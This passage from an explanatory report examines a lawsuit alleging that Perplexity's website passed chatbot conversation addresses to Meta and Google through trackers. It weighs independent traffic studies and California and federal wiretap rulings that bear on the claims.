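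This record supports a modest version of the alleged exchange. Perplexity had a use for the tools, and Meta and Google receive data from websites that install them, including those of thousands of retailers and newspapers. The record does not show that Perplexity meant to hand over conversations, because a company that put the Pixel on every page to measure its ads could have exposed chat addresses through carelessness.

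In May 2025, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said on a podcast that the company wanted to use Comet to track what people did across the web and build advertising profiles of them. His statement gives some reason to doubt that Perplexity was indifferent to users' data. But Perplexity planned to collect that data for its own use, and giving chats to Meta and Google would have helped two much larger competitors for advertising money. Internal emails and the settings of Perplexity's Pixel would be far better evidence of what the company intended.

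### Meta's and Google's replies

Noel's lawyers alleged that Meta and Google "knew" the data included intimate health and financial information and let the sharing continue because such data was vital to their businesses. They also alleged that the two companies could use the data to target ads and could resell it.

Meta's spokesperson cited a help page whose rule against sending Meta sensitive information places responsibility on Perplexity. The rule may also help Meta argue that it did not want the data, but the spokesperson did not say whether Meta had checked what it received from Perplexity.

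Google responded to more of the allegations in its statement to Ars Technica. It said it has "strict policies against advertising based on sensitive information," which addresses scenarios like the liver cancer ads, and that it does not sell personal information, which addresses the claim about reselling. Google also said that Analytics data does not identify individuals by default, but that assurance does not cover DoubleClick or Google Ads, which Noel had also named. Neither company told reporters whether it had received questions or chat addresses from Perplexity.

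## What independent researchers measured

Perplexity, Meta and Google never said what Perplexity's trackers sent, but anyone can record the data that leaves their own browser. Researchers in Madrid did this and saw Perplexity's website send chat links to Meta until April 3, 2026, which supports the main allegation against Meta. They listed no similar transfer to Google and had no evidence that Meta opened the links. Two American teams also tested Perplexity and found less, probably in part because the site no longer had the Meta Pixel.

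### LeakyLM's findings on Perplexity

IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, published its results in May 2026 on a web page called LeakyLM. The results cover the chatbots Perplexity, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. The researchers used each one in a browser and recorded which outside companies received data and what the data contained. They tested with and without a login, with different types of account, with cookies accepted and rejected, and with private modes on and off.

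They named three companies that received data from Perplexity's website:

- Meta received the chat address and the `_fbp` cookie, which identifies a browser, until April 3.
- Datadog, which sells software for monitoring websites, received the chat address, the user's unhashed email address, the time zone and a device ID.
- Singular, a marketing service, received the user's hashed email address and details of the browser and operating system.

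LeakyLM marks the transfers to Datadog and Singular as happening "always," so rejecting cookies apparently did not stop them. The browser sent the email addresses while people were using the chatbot, not only when they signed up. Noel did not sue Datadog or Singular.

A Perplexity chat address contained roughly the first 30 characters of the opening question, less than Noel's lawyers alleged. In their liver cancer example, those characters are "What is the best treatment for," which leaves out the disease. A shorter question, such as "Is liver cancer curable?", would appear in full. Perplexity may also have used longer addresses earlier in the period the lawsuit covers.

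The cut-off made little difference for guests, because anyone with the address of a guest's chat could open the whole conversation. Only account holders could open their own chats, unless they shared them.

When an account holder made a chat visible to everyone, the chat kept the same address that the Pixel had already reported to Meta. Meta could therefore have received an address that it could not open until the user shared the chat. It could then have obtained the full conversation, but only for chats that account holders chose to share.

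The researchers wrote that "we do not yet have evidence that conversations are read by trackers." A browser test could hardly have produced such evidence, since it records only what a company receives, not what the company later does with it.

The finding about Meta is also less detailed than the others. According to LeakyLM's timeline, the researchers first noticed the trackers while examining traffic from Perplexity and Grok, but Perplexity had removed the Pixel before they began systematic tests. They do not say whether Meta received chat addresses from every type of account or only from users who had accepted cookies.

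### The follow-up study and Perplexity's app

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) extended the project to the websites of nine chatbots and the Android apps of eight. The researchers ran the tests in Spain in May 2026 with questions about health, as Rijo (2026) reported in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. All nine chatbots contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the websites and three of the apps sent out data from the conversation, such as its address, title or the text of a question.

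Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that Perplexity's Android app, one of the three, sent the text users typed to Wingify, a testing service that Noel had not sued. This revealed more than anything the researchers reported about Perplexity's website, where outside companies received only the beginning of a question.

The app also contained Google's Firebase, as did the other seven apps. Firebase is one of the six tools in Noel's complaint, so the test supports his claim that Perplexity used it, but it does not show that Firebase received any questions.

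The follow-up study also compared free accounts with paid ones, whose holders Noel left out of his classes. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the study found no clear difference in tracking between the two. That result covers all nine chatbots in May, after Perplexity had stopped sending chat addresses to Meta.

The researchers also tested whether anyone was reading the chats by putting links into conversations and waiting to see who opened them. Links in Grok chats received 70 visits over hours and days, from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries. A person or automated system had evidently found the links, but not necessarily through a tracker, because Grok's chats were open to anyone with the address. In the other test, Perplexity itself repeatedly opened the links, even when instructed not to in the question. According to Zahn, the researchers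 had no evidence that the companies receiving the data had read the conversations.

### The removal of the Meta Pixel

Perplexity stopped sending chat addresses to Meta on April 3, three days after Noel filed his complaint. LeakyLM calls this "possibly" a response to the lawsuit in one place and "likely" one in another, citing only the timing as support.

The timing makes the lawsuit a plausible reason for Perplexity to have removed the tracker, because reporters had been asking the company about the suit since at least March 31. The researchers say their work did not prompt the change, and they did not report their findings to data protection authorities until April 13. But only Perplexity's internal messages could show why it removed the tracker. Websites change their trackers often, and the company could have had another reason, such as a change in how it bought ads.

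Even if Perplexity removed the tracker because of the lawsuit, it was not admitting that the tracking was illegal. Removing a tracker takes little work and limits the number of new chats that a plaintiff can sue over.

Guest chats stayed public after the removal. An FAQ on the LeakyLM site says they were public "until the Meta Pixel was removed," but the site's table still lists them as readable without a login, and Cornelißen reports the same result from the follow-up study. The removal only stopped Meta from receiving new addresses through the Pixel, so nobody who tested Perplexity after April 3 could check what the Pixel had been sending.

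### What the Davis researchers found

Jazlan and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, released their study on April 30, 2026 and revised it on May 13, according to PPC Land. They do not give their test dates, but their reference list shows they visited the chatbots' websites on April 27. They probably tested Perplexity after the Pixel was gone. That timing fits their results, since they saw six chatbots, but not Perplexity, send Meta the `_fbp` cookie.

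The researchers registered a new account with each of the 20 chatbots, asked "pregnancy test near me" and recorded the traffic from when the page began to load until the answer was complete. They then searched each recording for the question, keywords from it, the chat's address and the account holder's details. They also searched for hashed and encoded versions, so a scrambled email address would still have turned up.

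Seventeen of the 20 chatbots shared information with at least one outside company. Fifteen shared the chat's address or identifier. That count appears to include Google's Gemini, but the paper says Gemini contacted only Google's domains, so 14 may be more accurate. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn shared readable text from conversations with Microsoft's session-replay tool.

Perplexity was one of the 17, but not among the 15 or the three. No outside company received the question, a keyword from it, or the chat's address or identifier. The same was true of only four other chatbots: Meta AI, Duck.ai, OpenRouter and Mistral.

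This is fairly strong evidence about that one session. The question is only 22 characters long, so it would have fit in a Perplexity chat address, and the researchers searched for the word "pregnancy" by itself. If a tracker had received the address in any form the researchers could decode, they would probably have found it.

The results for email addresses and names are harder to interpret because those rows of Jazlan and colleagues' results table include data that a chatbot's website sends to the chatbot company itself. This is unremarkable, since the company needs an email address to run the account. Perplexity's traffic contained the test user's name and email address. The researchers describe only one outside recipient, Singular, which received the hashed email address and a Perplexity cookie that identifies the visitor. They do not describe any outside company receiving the name.

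Singular is the only recipient that both teams found. The hashed email address could help Singular recognise the same person elsewhere, but it would not reveal what that person had asked Perplexity.

### Incognito mode

Jazlan and colleagues repeated the test in the private modes of seven chatbots, including Perplexity's Incognito mode. (They give the number as ten on their project page, but mark seven in the paper.) None of the seven sent any part of the conversation or any of the user's details to an outside company.

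The researchers also report that the number of connections between chatbots and outside domains fell from 178 to 13 in private mode. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 178 covers all 20 chatbots and the 13 covers only those with a private mode. SeaArt, for example, has no private mode and contacted 13 advertising companies in a single normal session.

Perplexity was one of five chatbots that still contacted outside companies in private mode. The five contacted only Datadog, Google and the map provider Mapbox, so Perplexity must have contacted at least one of these. Such a connection reveals the visitor's IP address, but the researchers did not find the user's question or account details in it.

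This result is good news for anyone who has used Incognito mode since late April 2026, but it is little evidence for or against Noel's allegation, which concerns an earlier period when the Pixel was still on the site. The researchers also started recording only when the private session began, so they would have missed anything the website sent while the user was logging in or loading the normal page.

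The LeakyLM FAQ says that chat addresses and identifying data went to outside companies "regardless of whether you used private or incognito mode." That statement covers four chatbots together, and the detailed results for Perplexity include no separate result for Incognito. Neither team has published a test of Perplexity's Incognito mode from when the Pixel was active.

### Why the two studies disagree about chat addresses

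According to LeakyLM, Perplexity's website sent chat addresses to Meta and Datadog. Jazlan and colleagues found that it sent them to no outside company. The studies' dates probably explain why their findings on Meta differ. The dates do not explain the difference on Datadog as easily, because the IMDEA researchers described that transfer as still happening in May.

Account type is unlikely to explain the difference between the IMDEA and Davis results. The Davis researchers used a registered account, and the IMDEA researchers must have too, because they saw Datadog receive an email address along with the chat address. Cookie choices are also unlikely to explain it if the transfer "always" happened.

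The two teams may have classified the same traffic differently. When a chatbot's website sends data to Datadog through the website's own domain, as ChatGPT's did, Jazlan and colleagues count it as data the chatbot company sends to itself. If Perplexity's website did the same, they would report that no outsider received the chat address, the other team would report that Datadog did, and both would be accurate.

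The Davis researchers may also have stopped recording too early, since they asked one question and ended the session when the answer was complete. Some trackers send their data later or wait for the user to do something else. *Penny for Your Prompts*, by Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) at Stony Brook University in New York, tested different user actions separately on nine chatbots that had sent questions or titles to trackers. Six sent the information as soon as the user submitted a question, and all nine did when the user moved to an earlier chat, so a test with a single question would have missed three.

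Perplexity could also have changed its website between the two tests. Cornelißen's summary of the follow-up study names ChatGPT and Claude, but not Perplexity, as the websites that sent chat identifiers to Datadog. However, the summary counts full chat addresses separately and does not name every website that sent them, so the omission is only weak evidence of a change.

Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbots, including Perplexity, between May 6 and May 20, 2026. They asked two questions in separate chats and switched between the chats. Of the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 sent the title of a chat to a tracker, and four of those also sent the user's exact question. Perplexity sent trackers neither the chat title nor the exact question.

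That does not settle the disagreement, because they searched for complete titles and complete questions. A Perplexity chat address contains only the start of a question, with hyphens instead of spaces, so it would not have matched. Their result makes it unlikely that Perplexity's website was sending trackers whole questions in May 2026, but does not show whether it was sending chat addresses. They published their recordings for all 42 chatbots, so another researcher could search the Perplexity files for chat addresses.

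All these studies rely on very few sessions. Jazlan and colleagues recorded one normal session and at most one private session per chatbot, and Oliveira and colleagues analysed each combination of settings once. Companies often show different versions of a website to different users, so two careful teams could get different results in the same week. None of the studies followed Perplexity's website over the three years Noel wanted his suit to cover.

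### The criticism of LeakyLM

The LeakyLM research appeared under the headline "Your AI Assistant Is Leaking Your Conversations." In a piece also called *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner objected that the headline was more dramatic than the evidence supported, since the researchers acknowledged they had no sign of trackers reading chats. The blogger argued that a chat's address exposes the conversation only if other people can use it to open the chat, which was true of Grok and "some Perplexity configurations" but not of ChatGPT or Claude. For those two, the researchers had shown that outside companies received chat addresses, titles and identifiers, which the blogger called a privacy concern but not a leak of conversations in the ordinary sense.

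The criticism of the headline is fair. The researchers did not find that Meta or Google had copies of people's ChatGPT conversations, but someone who read only the headline would probably think the companies did.

IMDEA Networks' press release was also misleading about Perplexity. In the release, *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (May 6, 2026), one of the researchers says that Grok and Perplexity "send" chat addresses to trackers such as the Meta Pixel. The researchers noted on their website that Perplexity had stopped sending them to Meta a month earlier. The release does describe the findings as preliminary.

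Before April 3, Meta received Perplexity chat addresses along with a browser identifier, and some of those addresses were open links to guests' full conversations. This is the finding that matters most to Noel's case, and the criticism does not undermine it. The researchers' concession means only that Meta may never have opened those links.

The objection also understates how much a title, or the first 30 characters of a question, can reveal without access to the chat.

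### Perplexity compared with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok

The table shows what LeakyLM reported about the four websites in May 2026.

| Chatbot | Who could open a chat address by default | Which companies received chat information |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Anyone, for guest chats; only the owner, for account holders' chats | Meta (until April 3) and Datadog received the address |
| ChatGPT | Only the owner | Google Analytics received the address and title when the user had a free account and was logged in |
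| Claude | Only the owner | Intercom, a customer-support tool, received the address; Datadog and eleven marketing and analytics services did too if the user accepted cookies |
| Grok | Anyone, unless the user restricted access | Google received the address and title; Meta and TikTok did too if the user accepted cookies |

Grok had the most serious problems. Its chats were open by default even for people with accounts, and when a user shared one, TikTok's tracker could receive a screenshot and the exact words of a message. Some of Grok's data also reached Meta and TikTok through server-side tracking.

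Perplexity's guest chats had the same basic weakness, because an advertising company received links to them that anyone could open. Account holders' chats were better protected. ChatGPT and Claude also sent chat addresses to outside companies, but those companies could use an address to read a chat only if the user had shared it.

Bekos and colleagues report that ChatGPT and Grok have since removed the trackers that collected chat titles. Cornelißen reports that Grok's chat links were still public on September 10, 2026.

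You.com, a competitor of Perplexity, is the chatbot that most closely matches Noel's description of a "full-string URL." Bekos and colleagues found that You.com put the user's whole question in the page's address, where Google's advertising trackers collected it. Google received an average of 92 requests containing the question each time the user submitted one. This is the kind of sharing that Noel alleged, but the researchers did not find it at Perplexity.

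### The main allegations and the evidence

In this table, "not confirmed" means researchers looked at the issue at least in part but did not establish the claim. "Not tested" means none of the studies reported a test that could have established it.

| Allegation | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's website used the Meta Pixel | Confirmed | LeakyLM reports that it was active until April 3, 2026 |
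| Meta received chat addresses | Confirmed | They arrived with the `_fbp` cookie, until the same date |
| The address contained the whole opening question | Partly confirmed | It contained about 30 characters, enough for a short question |
| Anyone with the address could read a guest's chat | Confirmed | Guest chats opened without a login |
| Meta obtained complete conversations | Not confirmed | Meta had open links to guest chats, but there is no evidence that it opened them |
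| Google received questions or chat addresses from the website | Not confirmed | LeakyLM lists no transfer from Perplexity to Google, and Jazlan and colleagues found no chat content going to any outside company |
| Meta and Google received users' email addresses | Not confirmed | The researchers saw email addresses go to Datadog and Singular |
| Meta received users' Facebook IDs | Not tested | The studies report no test of Perplexity in a browser logged in to Facebook |
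| The sharing continued in Incognito mode | Not confirmed | LeakyLM makes only a general statement about four chatbots; Jazlan and colleagues found no such sharing, probably after the Pixel's removal |
| Meta and Google received the suggested follow-up questions that users clicked | Not tested | The studies report no test of these clicks on Perplexity |
| Perplexity sent data to Meta from its own servers | Not tested | A browser recording cannot show this |
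| Perplexity's app sent chats to Google through Firebase | Not confirmed | The Android app contained Firebase, but the typed text went to Wingify |
| Meta and Google used the chats to target ads | Not tested | This would require the companies' internal records |

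## Whether wiretap law covers this tracking

Researchers confirmed that Meta received Perplexity chat addresses, some of which opened whole conversations. To win his wiretap claims, Noel also had to show that Meta or Google was an outsider to his chats, that what it received counts as the contents of a message, and that it obtained those contents while they were still in transit. Judges disagree most about the timing. Less than six months before Noel sued, Judge Chhabria ruled against another website visitor on that point in a case about the same Meta tracker.

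### What the two laws require

Section 631(a) of CIPA has four clauses, and suits over website trackers mostly rely on two. The second clause covers anyone who "reads, or attempts to read, or to learn the contents or meaning" of a message in transit without the consent of everyone in the conversation. The fourth covers anyone who helps another person do so.

Users send their questions to Perplexity's servers, so the user and the company are the two parties to a chat. Perplexity cannot wiretap messages addressed to itself, so a suit like Noel's has to treat Meta and Google as the eavesdroppers and Perplexity as their helper. Some courts have read the fourth clause as making a party to a conversation liable for such help (Mayer Brown, 2025). Perplexity can be liable under that clause only if Meta and Google broke the second.

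ECPA's main prohibition, section 2511 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, bars people from intentionally intercepting a message, which means acquiring its contents with a device. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in 2002 that interception has to happen during transmission, not after the message is stored.

| | CIPA section 631(a) | ECPA section 2511 |
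|---|---|---|
| What the outsider has to do | Read the message, or try to read or learn its contents | Acquire its contents with a device |
| When | In transit | During transmission |
| Whose consent makes it legal | Everyone in the conversation | Any one party, which can be the website |
| Limit on that consent | None | It does not count if the purpose was a crime or a tort |
| Liability for helping | Yes | Courts disagree about private suits |

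### Consent under the federal law

A company that installs the Meta Pixel has normally agreed to let Meta receive what the Pixel reports. Under ECPA, Perplexity's agreement would be enough to make the interception legal, even if no user knew about it. Under CIPA, users would also have to agree.

Under an exception in ECPA, one party's consent does not protect someone who intercepts a message in order to commit a crime or a tort, which is a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy. In a case about hidden cameras, the Ninth Circuit held in 1999 that a wrongful recording does not meet this test by itself, and that the person recording must have intended to use it for a further wrong. Noel would therefore have had to show how Meta or Google intended to use the chats, and that this use was itself a crime or a tort.

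The obvious purpose is advertising, and judges disagree about whether that is enough for the exception to apply. In 2022, a federal judge in San Francisco noted that several earlier decisions had refused to apply it to defendants whose main motive was to make money. Judge Susan Illston of the same court took the opposite view in January 2026, in *Krzyzek v. OpenX*. OpenX is a data broker whose tracker allegedly follows people across many websites and links their activity to individual profiles. It argued that the websites had agreed to the tracker and that it wanted to make money, not to injure anyone. According to the National Law Review's *CROSS SITE TRACKING SURVIVES* (2026), Illston agreed with other recent rulings that a company can intend both to profit and to injure, and she let the ECPA claim proceed.

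Noel's allegation that Meta and Google used the chats to target ads would have fitted Illston's approach. But both companies have policies on sensitive information and could have cited them to deny any wrongful purpose. Federal claims over trackers have also not always survived. Richards, a consultant, discusses the dismissal of a proposed class action against the insurer Blue Shield of California in *Calif. Wiretap Ruling May Reshape Pixel Tracking Litigation*, and argues that such complaints tend to oversimplify how browsers work.

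### Whether Meta and Google were outsiders

People can record their own phone calls without breaking section 631, and the company that made the recorder has not eavesdropped on anyone. Website operators and their vendors argue that tracking software is the same kind of tool as the recorder. Courts have developed two tests to decide when that is true.

Under the "extension" test, a vendor counts as part of the website if it only collects and stores data on the website's behalf. In a 2021 case, a judge dismissed a wiretap claim against the diet app Noom because its session-replay vendor, FullStory, kept the recordings for Noom, and the plaintiffs did not allege that FullStory used them for anything else.

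Under the "capability" test, a plaintiff has to show only that the vendor could use the data for its own purposes, not that it did. Some coverage of Noel's case misstates this test.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, the plaintiffs phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu, whose customer service lines used a Google AI product that allegedly transcribed and analysed the calls. Google's terms said it would not train its models on a client's data without the client's permission. Judge Rita Lin held in February 2025 that Google could still be an outsider because it had the ability to use the calls for itself. Under the extension test, Google would have had a much better chance of getting the case dismissed.

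Illston chose the capability test in August 2025 in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*. A woman had phoned Domino's to order a pizza, and ConverseNow's AI assistant took the call and recorded her name, address and card details. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that ConverseNow allegedly used such calls to improve its own product, which made it plausible that the company was more than an extension of Domino's. The plaintiff therefore alleged actual use, which is more than the test requires.

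Meta would probably be an outsider to a Perplexity chat under both tests, because it can use Pixel data to improve the software that decides what its users see, as well as to report to the website that installed the tracker. Google's position depends more on the product. DoubleClick serves Google's own advertising business. Google describes Analytics as a service whose data its clients manage, which supports treating it as an extension. Under the capability test, that argument works only if Google could not use the data for itself, and a judge would be unlikely to decide that before seeing the contracts and settings.

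Meta could also argue that it was a party to a separate message, since the browser sends one request to Perplexity and another to Meta. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in 2020, in a case about Facebook buttons on other companies' websites. It held that a company does not become a party to a conversation by having the browser secretly send it a copy. Federal trial judges in California must follow that decision.

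### Whether a chat address is the "contents" of a message

ECPA defines a message's contents as information about its "substance, purport, or meaning," and the Ninth Circuit uses the same definition for CIPA. This excludes routine details, such as who sent a message and where it went. A web address can count as contents or as a routine detail, because it directs the browser to a page and may also describe what is on it.

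The Ninth Circuit made this distinction in 2014, in a case against Facebook and the games company Zynga. Advertisers had received users' Facebook IDs and the addresses of the pages they were viewing. The court held that these were not the contents of a communication, but said that an address containing a search term could be.

A Perplexity chat address resembled the search example because it contained the start of the user's first question. Most judges would say that an address containing a whole short question, such as "Is liver cancer curable?", reveals something about the message's meaning. But Perplexity could argue that a fragment such as "What is the best treatment for" is not contents. Whether an address counts as contents might therefore differ from chat to chat, which would make it harder to decide the claims of a whole class together.

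Recent rulings favour Noel on this element. In *Krzyzek*, Illston accepted that "full-string URLs," the phrase Noel's lawyers also used, can be contents when they include the titles of articles people read. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Favors Robust Privacy Protections Under CIPA*, the appeals court revived a suit against the department store Bloomingdale's because the plaintiff had adequately alleged that a session-replay vendor received the contents of her communications. Chhabria ruled against the plaintiff in the eating disorder case described below, but agreed with her that detailed page addresses were contents.

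Page titles and button labels would also count as contents by the same reasoning, most clearly when the label is a suggested follow-up question. In the eating disorder case, Meta had received the answer a visitor clicked but not the question, and Chhabria still thought the answer was probably contents. However, no researcher has confirmed that Perplexity sent page titles or follow-up questions to Meta.

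An open link to a guest's chat is harder to classify. A user could reasonably see little difference between sending the link and sending the text. But the plaintiffs in the Zynga case similarly argued that advertisers could use the Facebook ID and page address to find a person's profile and read what was there. The court answered that identifying information is not the contents of a message. Noel could have replied that a chat link leads to the message itself, not to a profile.

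ECPA also permits people to intercept messages on a system set up so that the general public can readily access them. Defendants could argue that this exception covers Perplexity guests' chats, because anyone with a chat's address could open it. The obvious problem with this argument is that most people could not find a guest's chat until a tracker or a user passed on its address.

### The *Eating Recovery Center* ruling

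Eating Recovery Center, a company that treats people with eating disorders, had the Meta Pixel on its website from 2019 to 2024, mostly to make its advertising more effective. It used the standard settings, so Meta received the address of each page people visited, how long they stayed, the page they came from and some of the buttons they clicked. The website told visitors that their communications were "100% confidential."

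A California woman diagnosed with anorexia visited the website in June 2022, apparently to look into treatment. The same day, she began seeing Facebook ads from the company and other mental health services. She saw 15 of the company's ads over the next 14 months. In October 2023 she sued the company as Jane Doe, on behalf of a proposed class.

Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided Doe's CIPA claim in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025). He ruled at summary judgment on October 17, after both sides had gathered evidence about how the Pixel worked. He had to decide whether Meta read Doe's messages, or tried to read or learn their contents, while they were in transit.

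Before storing data from a website, Meta runs the page addresses through a filter that removes information it does not want to keep. Doe first argued that this counted as reading. Chhabria held that it did not, because reading requires some effort to understand what a message means. He compared the filter to someone sorting mail.

Chhabria also held that the filter ran too late, because the visitor's message to the website was no longer in transit. The two sides agreed that the browser sent data to Meta about 0.2 seconds after it sent the visitor's action to the website. The data was encrypted and travelled in small packets, which Meta had to put back together before it could use them. By then, the original message had reached the website.

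He acknowledged that this result was strange, because Meta does essentially the same thing whether it receives the data a second before the website or a second after. But he thought "in transit" could sensibly mean only the journey from the sender to the intended recipient.

Doe's other argument was stronger, and Chhabria had suggested it himself at the hearing. The second clause also covers someone who attempts "to learn" a message's contents. On this reading, Meta could break the law by intercepting a message in transit while planning to analyse it later. Chhabria called this reading plausible but rejected it for two reasons.

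The neighbouring section of CIPA, section 632, bars people from eavesdropping on or recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. If intercepting and saving a message were enough to break section 631, section 632 would seem to add nothing for this kind of internet message.

The more important reason was that CIPA is a criminal law. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and California courts also do this when someone uses such a law in a civil suit. Several other federal courts have declined to apply the rule in these cases, according to Perkins Coie's *Court Grants Summary Judgment for CIPA Defendant* (2025).

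Chhabria reached his conclusion "without a great deal of confidence." He called CIPA's language "a total mess" and said that judges, probably including himself, had been inconsistent about the transit requirement. He also complained that companies could not tell what was legal. He urged California's legislature to replace the law, ideally by starting from scratch. Until then, he wrote, courts should generally choose the narrower reading.

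The second clause also applies while a message "is being sent from, or received at" a place in California. Chhabria quoted these words in the ruling but did not discuss whether they cover the moment when a message arrives. A plaintiff could argue that this wording makes the 0.2 seconds less important, but defendants would reply that a message that has already arrived is no longer "being" received.

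### Applying the in-transit rule to a Perplexity chat

On Chhabria's reading, Noel's claim would have succeeded only if Meta had received his question before Perplexity did and had tried to understand it during that time. The second condition alone would defeat most claims, because computers process an enormous number of Pixel reports automatically.

The first condition is also hard to meet because of how chat pages work. When a user types a question, the browser sends it to Perplexity. The chat then gets its own address, which includes the start of the question, and the Pixel can report that address to Meta only after it exists. If Perplexity created the address on its own servers, it already had the question. Noel's lawyers alleged that the information reached Meta and Google before Perplexity. A timestamped recording of the traffic could have settled the order, but only if it was made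 before April 3, when Perplexity stopped sending chat addresses to Meta.

Open links do not avoid the problem. If Meta had opened one an hour later and read the whole chat, it would have read a stored copy, not a conversation in transit. That may still be a worse invasion of privacy than receiving the address. A claim based on any reports Perplexity sent from its own servers would have the same weakness, since Perplexity must receive a question before it can pass it on.

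Chhabria's reasoning was a weaker objection to the federal claim because ECPA covers someone who acquires a message's contents, even if they don't read them. Meta would still have had to acquire the message during transmission, so the order of events would have mattered for the federal claim too.

### Judges who read the rule differently

Judge Charles Breyer had read the rule narrowly before Chhabria did. In April 2025, he ruled for the insurer Prudential because data from its session-replay tool became readable only after the software had stored and reassembled it, according to Inside Class Actions' *2025 Website Wiretapping Roundup* (2026). Other judges have accepted claims where the outsider received the message at almost the same moment as the website.

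In *Krzyzek*, Illston found that the plaintiffs had adequately described interception in real time. One had applied for health insurance on the Covered California website, and another had read articles on Bon Appétit's website. They alleged that OpenX's tracker began collecting full page addresses "within seconds" of their arrival. OpenX replied that any interception happened after the messages had reached the websites. Illston contrasted the plaintiffs' claims with an older case in which someone got into emails that were already in the recipient's account. *Krzyzek* then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

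Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reached a similar result on June 17, 2026, almost seven weeks after Noel dropped his case. Jonathan Lynch had sued the online pharmacy Express Scripts over its use of the Pixel. According to Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026), he alleged that Meta learned what he sent through the customer portal before Express Scripts did. The judge found this sufficient for the suit to proceed. Noel's lawyers had made much the same allegation about Perplexity.

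All four judges sit in the Northern District of California, and none has to follow the others' rulings. But the rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they came at different stages. When a defendant asks for dismissal at the start, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Illston and Martínez-Olguín therefore accepted allegations about timing that evidence might later disprove, while Chhabria and Breyer had the evidence when they ruled.

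Chhabria himself had let Doe's claim past that first stage in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but Doe lost 16 months later. The plaintiffs in *Krzyzek* and the Express Scripts case could still lose too, although there is also a real legal disagreement about whether receiving a message is enough or the outsider has to read it in transit.

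### The Flo verdict

Meta's best-known courtroom defeat over trackers came on August 1, 2025, when a jury in San Francisco found that it had violated CIPA by collecting information from the period-tracking app Flo. The verdict did not involve the in-transit rule. The app asked new users questions such as whether they wanted to get pregnant, and Meta's code inside the app sent the answers to Meta. Google and another defendant had settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it.

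The verdict was under section 632, the eavesdropping and recording provision, which doesn't require that a communication be intercepted in transit. Judge James Donato had refused to certify a class for the section 631 claim, so the jury never considered it, and the verdict doesn't prove that trackers break section 631.

*Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc.* (2025) is still relevant to chatbots because Meta raised defences that it could also use for a chat page. Meta argued that the Flo app had sent it separate messages, which were only "secondhand repetitions" of what users had told Flo. In the post-trial order, Judge Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument because the evidence showed Meta's code recording the answers as users gave them. He also rejected the claim that software cannot be a recording "device."

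Meta had also told app developers not to send it health information, but Donato held that the jury could give more weight to what Meta did. A Meta manager had known since 2016 that the code might send health information, and the company did not restrict it until 2019. Meta's spokesperson likewise responded to Noel's suit by pointing to a rule against sending sensitive data. Noel would have needed similar evidence that Meta knew what it was getting from chatbots.

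Chatbot users could avoid the dispute over transit by suing under Section 632, which Chhabria himself wrote would seem to cover a company that intercepts and records messages. But the section protects only confidential conversations. In 2010, a California appeals court held that a man could not reasonably expect an online chat to go unrecorded. Chatbot users may face the same problem, because a chatbot usually saves a transcript that they can see. Incognito users would have a better argument, since Perplexity had described their chats as anonymous and private.

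Donato refused to overturn the Flo verdict in September 2025. Later that month he signalled support for the plaintiffs' plan for calculating damages, which could involve some 1.6 million people, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). As of June 30, 2026, *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc.*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, gave no damages figure for Meta and listed an October 29 hearing on the other companies' settlements.

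### What the appeals court has decided

The Ninth Circuit could resolve the disagreement among the trial judges, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. In July 2025 it upheld a ruling for the shoe company Converse, whose website's customer chat ran on Salesforce's software. The plaintiff had no evidence that Salesforce read her messages in transit. This is the appeals decision closest to a chatbot case, but the court did not publish it as a precedent, so later judges do not have to follow it.

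The court's 2025 decision in *Popa v. Microsoft* concerns a separate requirement called standing, which lets people sue in federal court only if they have suffered a real injury. The plaintiff had browsed a pet supply website that used Microsoft's session-replay tool, and the court found nothing embarrassing or otherwise private in what the tool had recorded. Burns (2026), a Reed Smith lawyer who welcomes the decision as a defence for website operators, argues in *Post-Popa v. Microsoft, Courts in California Keep the Standing Bar High* that federal judges in California are applying it seriously. Illston, however, treated it as an ordinary application of existing law and found OpenX's alleged profiles far more invasive than the recording in *Popa*.

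Noel could probably have met this requirement for some of his chats. Chhabria wrote in the eating disorder case that a person might not have standing to sue over a leaked search for a football jersey, but would have standing over a leaked search for eating disorder treatment. A question about Canadian share buybacks is closer to the jersey search. Noel's questions about his family's savings and taxes are more personal, especially if a link exposed the figures he gave.

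### What the earlier ruling meant for Noel

Chhabria got the case by random assignment two days after Noel's lawyers filed it. He had already rejected a section 631 claim over the Meta Pixel and had said that courts should generally read CIPA narrowly.

The earlier ruling did not decide Noel's case. He might have survived a motion to dismiss by alleging that Meta received his questions first. He also had an ECPA claim, which Doe did not, and was suing over Google's trackers as well as Meta's. But to win under section 631, he would have needed evidence that the Pixel worked differently on Perplexity's website, or a new argument that changed Chhabria's mind.

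One can reasonably infer that this contributed to the dismissal on May 1, but Noel's lawyers gave no reason, and the timing only partly supports the inference. They knew who the judge was for four weeks before they dropped the case, and in that time they prepared and filed a corrected complaint. If the assignment alone had persuaded them to stop, they would probably have stopped sooner.

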